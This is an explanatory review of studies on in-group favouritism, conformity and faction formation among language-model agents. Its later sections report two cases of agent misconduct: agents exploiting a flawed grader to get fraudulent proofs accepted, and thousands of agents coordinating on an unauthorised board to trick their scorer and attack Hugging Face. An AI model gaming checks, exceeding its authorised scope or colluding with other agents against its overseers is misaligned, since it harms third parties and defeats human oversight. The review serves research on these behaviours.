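Wang and colleagues' agents could favour their group without giving anything up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) tested what happens when agents have to give up points to do so, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of each group and kept a log of what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate test decisions,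 in which it either had to give away all ten points or could keep as many as it liked.

Chen measured favouritism as the points for the in-group candidate minus the points for the out-group candidate. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees the group names but has no history. The history effect is the additional favouritism it shows when it has the log of the ten rounds.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
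|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Chen concludes that the large label effect comes mostly from the free task. But the drop in points overstates the change, because an agent that keeps some points has fewer left to divide unequally. In one variant of the prompt, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. Assuming agents were even-handed without labels, the in-group candidate still got about 4.3 of the remaining six points, or 72%, compared with 81% when agents gave away all ten points and the label effect was 6.23. The history effect also grew partly because agents with a history kept far fewer points on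 nearly every model, which left more to divide.

The label effect depends heavily on the prompt. In the free task, more than half of the splits gave one candidate everything. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut that share to 25%, and letting agents keep points reduced it to zero. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but in nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 points under every wording.

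### What the agents have seen their group do

Chen also replaced the real logs with invented ones, which gives better evidence because doing so could reverse the direction of the favouritism. The table shows favouritism in the costly version, with group labels hidden when the agent decided. In the last column, the groups favoured themselves, but the in-group candidate had been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate had been generous.

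| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Generous outsider, stingy insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All eighteen models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. GPT-6 Astra had seemed immune to favouritism only because it opened every real game with an even split and then saw only even splits. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

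Chen calls this conformity to observed group behaviour. For most models, it could also be consistency with their own past behaviour. GPT-4.1's favouritism was 5.36 when it saw only its own earlier gifts and 5.84 when it saw only everyone else's. Astra's was 0.23 and 4.96 in the same two conditions, which fits Chen's explanation better.

The last column shows the effect of reputation. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their group. Favouritism survived when Chen hid only the labels, because agents could still recognise individuals. When Chen also renamed the candidates, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. When labels were visible, agents extended their group's habits to strangers.

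Groups that had formed this way held together well. When Chen offered agents a free move to another group, agents on eight models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents left, but at most 3% did on six of the stronger models. On most models, agents gave an established member about nine points and a newcomer about one. An agent mistreated by two members of its own group turned against the whole group. A public reprimand from the other members repaired this better than an apology or the return of the points, although the victim still gave the culprits almost nothing.

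### Believing one's own group over the facts

Favouritism can also affect what agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), Lei, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values logic, and had it answer a multiple-choice question alone. Two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, then offered conflicting answers. When both answers were wrong, correctness could not explain a preference for either one.

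Lei and colleagues took agents that had first answered correctly and compared how often they switched to a wrong answer from a peer with a similar persona and from one with a dissimilar persona. On the MMLU-Pro question set, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's error 4.3 percentage points more often than the dissimilar peer's when the two peers differed little in their similarity to the agent, and 20.8 points more often when they differed most. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the gap rose from zero to 35.5 points. The source mattered less when only one peer spoke. GPT-4o adopted the error 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% from a dissimilar one, so much of the influence came from hearing another answer at all.

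When the personas were furthest apart, GPT-4o's accuracy was 52.8% if both peers were wrong, 58.0% if only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87.0% if only the similar peer was right. A correct answer from the dissimilar peer thus helped GPT-4o little. It helped Qwen3-8B more, raising its accuracy from 28.1% to 49.8%.

A persona can indicate expertise, so an engineer may have good reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question, although this can't explain why an artist would trust another artist on it. Removing the peers' personas reduced the bias, as did telling the agent to judge answers regardless of who gave them. This instruction worked better than two more elaborate methods.

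In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested twelve open models with bare group labels and stronger pressure, from seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time.

| How the prompt divided the groups | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
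| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |

The rejection of outsiders is the more striking effect, and it was largest for the meaningless colours. Rejecting outsiders helped the models here because the peers were always wrong. A model that discounts outsiders' answers without checking them would presumably also miss correct answers, as GPT-4o did in Lei and colleagues' test.

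In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, one dissenter who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, conformity instead rose to 21.4% when their own group was wrong and a single outsider was right. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity was then 6.7% without labels, 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, and only the colour labels still made a significant difference. Lei and colleagues' prompts told agents to give only the answer, so their results may also overstate the bias of models that reason first.

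### A label, a model or a style

Soffer and colleagues tested whether models conform more to peers labelled as members of their own model family. The prompt told each model its real family and varied only the peers' label, while the peers' wrong answer stayed the same. Ten of the twelve models conformed more to peers labelled as their own family. The average increase was not statistically significant across all twelve (p = 0.086), but it was when the researchers left out Llama-3.2-3B, an unusually conformist model. The other family was always GPT, so the lower trust in outsiders could be specific to GPT rather than apply to other families in general.

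A model could also favour its own text without being told who wrote it. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The same five models had written the model-written descriptions, so Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to compare how each model treated its own writing and that of the others.

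The models preferred machine-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time. Because the other models also liked GPT-4's text, GPT-4's preference for it doesn't show that it favours itself. Żatuchin therefore compared how often, on average, models chose their own text over human text with how often they chose another model's. For products, the rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points, so a large advantage is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Films came closest to a statistically significant advantage, at 5.4 points (p = 0.07).

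Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should weigh the analysis with this in mind. The analysis also covers only models from 2024 or earlier. Other studies that Żatuchin reviews give mixed results. Yang and colleagues had 20 models judge pairs of equally good answers, and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked their own down. Several studies found that models favour others from their family by 3 to 12 points. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, which would make preference for their own writing part of a broader preference for familiar style.

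These differences affect who is left out of the group. A label can divide two copies of the same model, while a preference for one's own model would divide models by developer or version. A shared taste in style separates all the models from people who write without one, even if no model recognises another or has any concept of a group.

### Choosing whom to link with

None of these experiments let agents build a network from scratch. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 to choose links on behalf of people in a network. The models preferred friends of friends, people with similar traits and people who already had many links.

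In the test with friends of friends, 50 agents started in two equal clusters. Two agents were linked with probability 50% if they were in the same cluster and 10% if they were not. Each agent then saw which friends it shared with the agents it wasn't yet linked to, and chose one of them to link to. More than half of the new links fell inside the agent's own cluster. Random choice would have put about 35% of them there, because an agent was already linked to more of its own cluster and so had fewer agents left to choose from in it.

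To test whether agents prefer to link with similar agents, Papachristou and Yuan gave each of 50 agents a random hobby, location and favourite colour, and let each form up to five links. The agents preferred others with the same traits, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. When the researchers added a lucky number, it had much less influence.

The models also chose among candidates drawn from real networks. In friendship data from one American college, GPT-4o mini gave the most weight to similarity. A one-unit increase in the standardised similarity score multiplied the odds of choosing a candidate by about 8.4, compared with 1.6 for shared friends and 1.4 for popularity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighted all three about equally. The preference for similar partners depends on what the link is for, since in a company network the models preferred people of a different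 rank, with employees linking to managers.

These choices produced communities with more internal links than chance would give, but that doesn't make them cliques whose members neglect everyone else. In a separate test in which models rewired an existing network, the average number of steps between two agents grew only slowly with the size of the network, so distant agents were still easy to reach. When Papachristou and Yuan required the chosen agent to agree to a link, it always did. The agents also earned nothing from their links, so they had no successful partners to return to. In the models of Skyrms and Pemantle, returning to successful partners, together with forgetting, closed the groups. Communities were more distinct when Papachristou and Yuan made the model's output less random, much as less exploration favoured cliques among simpler learners.

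### Replaying well-known experiments

Language models' training data probably covers Tajfel, Asch and the theory of social networks, so a model may recognise an experiment and produce the result associated with it. Chen cites a 2025 paper by Barrie and Törnberg, which argues that seemingly emergent behaviour in language models cannot be distinguished from leakage from their training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes criteria for valid experiments on societies of language models. According to Chen, it found that 90% of such studies break at least one of its principles, and audits show that most reported collective effects vanish or reverse under proper controls.

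An agent that favours its group because it was trained on text about people doing so still favours its group. The objection matters mainly for whether the behaviour would carry over to settings unlike the experiment. Wang and colleagues' result is among the most open to this doubt, since their task closely follows Tajfel's and the allocator gives up nothing. Papachristou and Yuan's tests are open to it too, because they study textbook principles and their prompts supply the information, such as shared friends, that those principles concern.

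Chen's invented histories partly answer the objection that models are reciting known human results. The models favoured the other group when the history showed their own group doing so, which a model reciting the usual minimal-group result would not do. But training text also describes people following the norms around them, and models tend to continue patterns in a prompt, so the reversal doesn't show that the conformity itself arose in the experiment. The models in Soffer and colleagues' study departed from the human result when a dissenter gave the right answer, which also counts against recitation. In Lei and colleagues' study, removing the peers' personas reduced the bias, so the personas contributed to it, but this doesn't show where the model learned to respond to them.

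The preference for machine-written text is the least open of these findings to the objection that the models were responding to cues about the study's purpose or copying human preferences. The models only chose between two descriptions, with no groups or labels to suggest what the researchers were looking for, and their choices differed sharply from those of the human judges.

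## Factions in large populations of language-model agents

In most of the experiments on favouritism, researchers sorted the language models into groups beforehand. A large population can also divide on its own into factions, which are sets of agents that pursue an aim or hold a position against others in the same population. Most controlled experiments have studied how populations come to agree, but their results also help explain when they fail to agree.

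### How a population settles on one name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, with no reward for agreement across the group. Each agent saw a record of its last five games, but the prompt didn't identify its partner or mention a larger population.

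All 24 agents ended up using the same letter. With three of the four models tested, the agents agreed within 15 rounds of play across the population. With Llama 2, the oldest model, they took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus in a similar number of rounds. Agents that train with one partner can keep a private convention, but these agents kept meeting new partners, so no small group could keep its own letter.

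In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents repeated a letter 99.4% of the time after it succeeded and switched letters 97.3% of the time after it failed. At first they chose Q and M about equally often, but after two failures, Llama 3.1 agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This made M slightly more common, so M succeeded more often and spread. Testing single agents on their first move would have missed this bias because their first choices were about even.

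Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. When there were too few committed agents to convert the rest, both letters remained in use, so the only lasting division in this experiment came from agents whose choice the researchers had fixed.

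Barrie and Törnberg aimed their objection about leaked training data at this study, and they called it trivial that a model repeats a word that has just succeeded. Ashery and colleagues point to the collective bias and the tipping points in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The bias is the better answer, because tipping points also occur in published human experiments that could be in a model's training data, while a preference for M that appears only after two failures is unlikely to have been learned from published text.

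### When a population is too large to agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the reward and the memory. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option closely followed the formula

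P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 50 agents are split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent picks the majority option 60% of the time, which matches the majority's current share, so the majority doesn't grow. At β = 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

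Full agreement takes more than a β above 1. At β = 1.5, the population settles at about 93% to 7% and a small minority remains. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that unanimity requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which it is very unlikely to agree:

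| Model | Estimated limit on group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

These models date from 2024, and the time GPT-4 Turbo took to reach agreement in a group of 1,000 comes from a single run. Öz (2026) reports the same limitations in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, based on the version published in *Science Advances*.

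In another simulation, a program split 150 Llama 3 agents until small, stable groups remained. Each agent had about ten chances to change its mind. If the population still disagreed, the program separated the two camps and gave each a new choice. One group of 25 quickly agreed and stayed together. The agents never chose to leave anyone, and each new choice started from random opinions, so the simulation shows how large a group of these agents can be and still agree, rather than how agents form factions.

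The cause of the limit is uncertain. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that agents recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but have more trouble recognising a narrow one as the list grows. If so, telling agents the totals might remove the limit. However, De Marzo and colleagues found that list length made no major difference in simple counting tests, and they attribute the limit to the social setting in the prompt.

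De Marzo told Öz that well-behaved agents could end up behaving harmfully as a group purely by conforming. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither option was right or wrong and agents had no reason to resist the majority.

### Coordinating or merely acting alike

Agents that make the same choice may be adjusting to each other, or they may be copies that react in the same way. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to distinguish these cases with a game that agents fail if they all act alike. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

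Suppose the target is 100 and the total is 60. If all ten agents add 8, the total rises to 140. If all ten then subtract 8, it falls back to 60. The group does better if some agents adjust their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

Riedl measures how much the guesses of two agents reveal about their guesses in the next round, and divides this information into four parts:

total = first agent only + second agent only + redundancy + synergy

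Redundancy is information that either agent's guess provides on its own, as when both agents always guess alike. Synergy is information that only the two guesses together provide. For example, if two agents guess high or low at random and the outcome depends only on whether their guesses match, neither guess alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly.

A second measure asks whether the group's error, the total minus the target, predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do:

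S = I(error now; next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; next error)

I(A; B) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A positive S indicates synergy, but a negative S doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts redundant guesses several times.

Because scores like these can be positive by chance, Riedl compares them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle reassigns guesses among the agents, which removes lasting roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but misaligns it with the others' patterns. If the real data score clearly higher than the shuffled data, the feature the shuffle removed contributed to the score.

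Groups of GPT-4.1 agents played the game under three prompts, with 200 groups per prompt. Synergy was above chance under all three. Agents developed more distinct roles when the prompt gave each one a persona, and still more when it also told them to think about what the others might do. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only with that last instruction, and most of this information was already available from pairs of agents. Success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often.

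*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for tests like this one because researchers often credit a team's success to synergy without checking. The test is less useful for a single group. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant S, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, and the effect became clear only when Riedl pooled the groups. The test could also miss a clique, because Riedl scores each group by the median over all pairs of agents, and a clique of three accounts for only three of the 45 pairs among ten agents.

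### Cheaters and whistleblowers

Riedl's agents had the same goal and couldn't communicate. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents could communicate and came into conflict. The researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 71 mathematics problems, some unsolved, and told them that their proofs must be genuine. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every successful submission.

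After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within another 27 minutes, the grader had accepted answers to all the remaining 34. The researchers sorted the agents into four roles:

| Role | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and raised objections |
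| Unaware | 62 | Never learned of the flaw |

The cheating side at first grew without recruiting anyone, because the library showed the fraudulent submissions to everyone. Agents later spread the method through private messages. Some agents saw that the grader had accepted these proofs and decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Each accepted answer also removed a problem from the pool, so honest agents lost work they had already done, and those who switched to cheating gave in to this competition.

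The whistleblowers had to rely on persuasion. One warned its peers privately, asked the organisers to disqualify the cheaters and stopped working in protest. Another complained on the public board, and several proposed fixes to the grader. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters 24 to 14 but couldn't stop them, because agents had no way to challenge or remove a submission and nobody was monitoring the reports. A few agents that had cheated also reported the flaw.

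The cheaters look more like agents copying a method that worked than an alliance. Clark mentions no agreement among them to share problems or exclude others, and when one cheater claimed a problem, the other cheaters could no longer claim it either. The whistleblowers come closer to a faction because they tried to win support against other agents, though Clark doesn't say how many of the 24 acted together. This was also a single run, and if one of the future whistleblowers had found the flaw first, it might have reported it before any fraudulent proof reached the library.

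### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group formed among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes the group in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate computer-security tasks. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

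About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that the test's developers had accidentally made impossible. This gave them a common aim of tricking the automatic scorer into passing them. The attack grew out of that effort, as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

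Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part in it. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

Roles developed within a day. The agent that set up the board began by asking for help with its own task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task took over much of the organising. This second agent sent about 20% of all work assignments at first and about 5% by 11 July, by which time other coordinators were active. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. When METR's investigators checked 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

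Some agents began to recruit others, seeking out those with little computing budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. Several of the recruits crashed or ended their own runs while supplying information to the others. An agent whose run has ended can't receive a favour in return, so direct reciprocity doesn't explain this help.

Agents on the board also formed subgroups. Those with identical tasks sometimes formed teams, and dozens or hundreds with different tasks worked together on larger projects. They adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, though conflicts still occurred. These subgroups resemble a division of labour more than cliques. When the attack began to make progress, hundreds of agents left other projects to join it.

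It is unclear how far the collaboration was emergent. Nobody told the agents to build the group, but one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work with others in certain cases. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Clark reports a similar case from a month earlier, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki to pool answers to a web-search task. Researchers found 18,000 of their posts.

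The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group, and suggests that the group's members were easier to influence because they were already misbehaving. In the DeepMind run, by contrast, the library exposed honest agents to the cheating, and 24 objected. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how the tens of thousands of others would have reacted.

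Another weakness of METR's account is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the more than one thousand very long transcripts. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They also couldn't determine how much the coordination helped, since the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period studied. Still, some of the experiments needed an agent to sacrifice its own task while others recorded the result, so no agent could have run them alone.

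### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Agents also interact without a common task on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) draws a link from each agent to every agent it has replied to. Only about 20% of these links are mutual, compared with 30–70% in some human social networks. Half of the agents had replied to at most one other agent, while a few had replied to very many. If the agents had formed close pairs like those in the models of Skyrms and Pemantle, many more of the links would have been mutual.

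An algorithm divided the Moltbook network into 14 communities, and the agents linked to a typical agent were often linked to each other. That alone doesn't indicate cliques, because agents that all reply to the same popular accounts can produce a similar pattern. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) therefore compared the network with random ones in which every agent kept the same number of links. Moltbook had fewer connected groups of three agents than these random networks, including fewer closed triangles and fewer groups with mutual replies.

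*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found several small clusters with no links to the main network, and these are the best candidates for cliques. Their members may prefer to interact with each other, or they may have posted too little for anyone else to reply. A map of replies isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether agents treat members of their own cluster better than outsiders.
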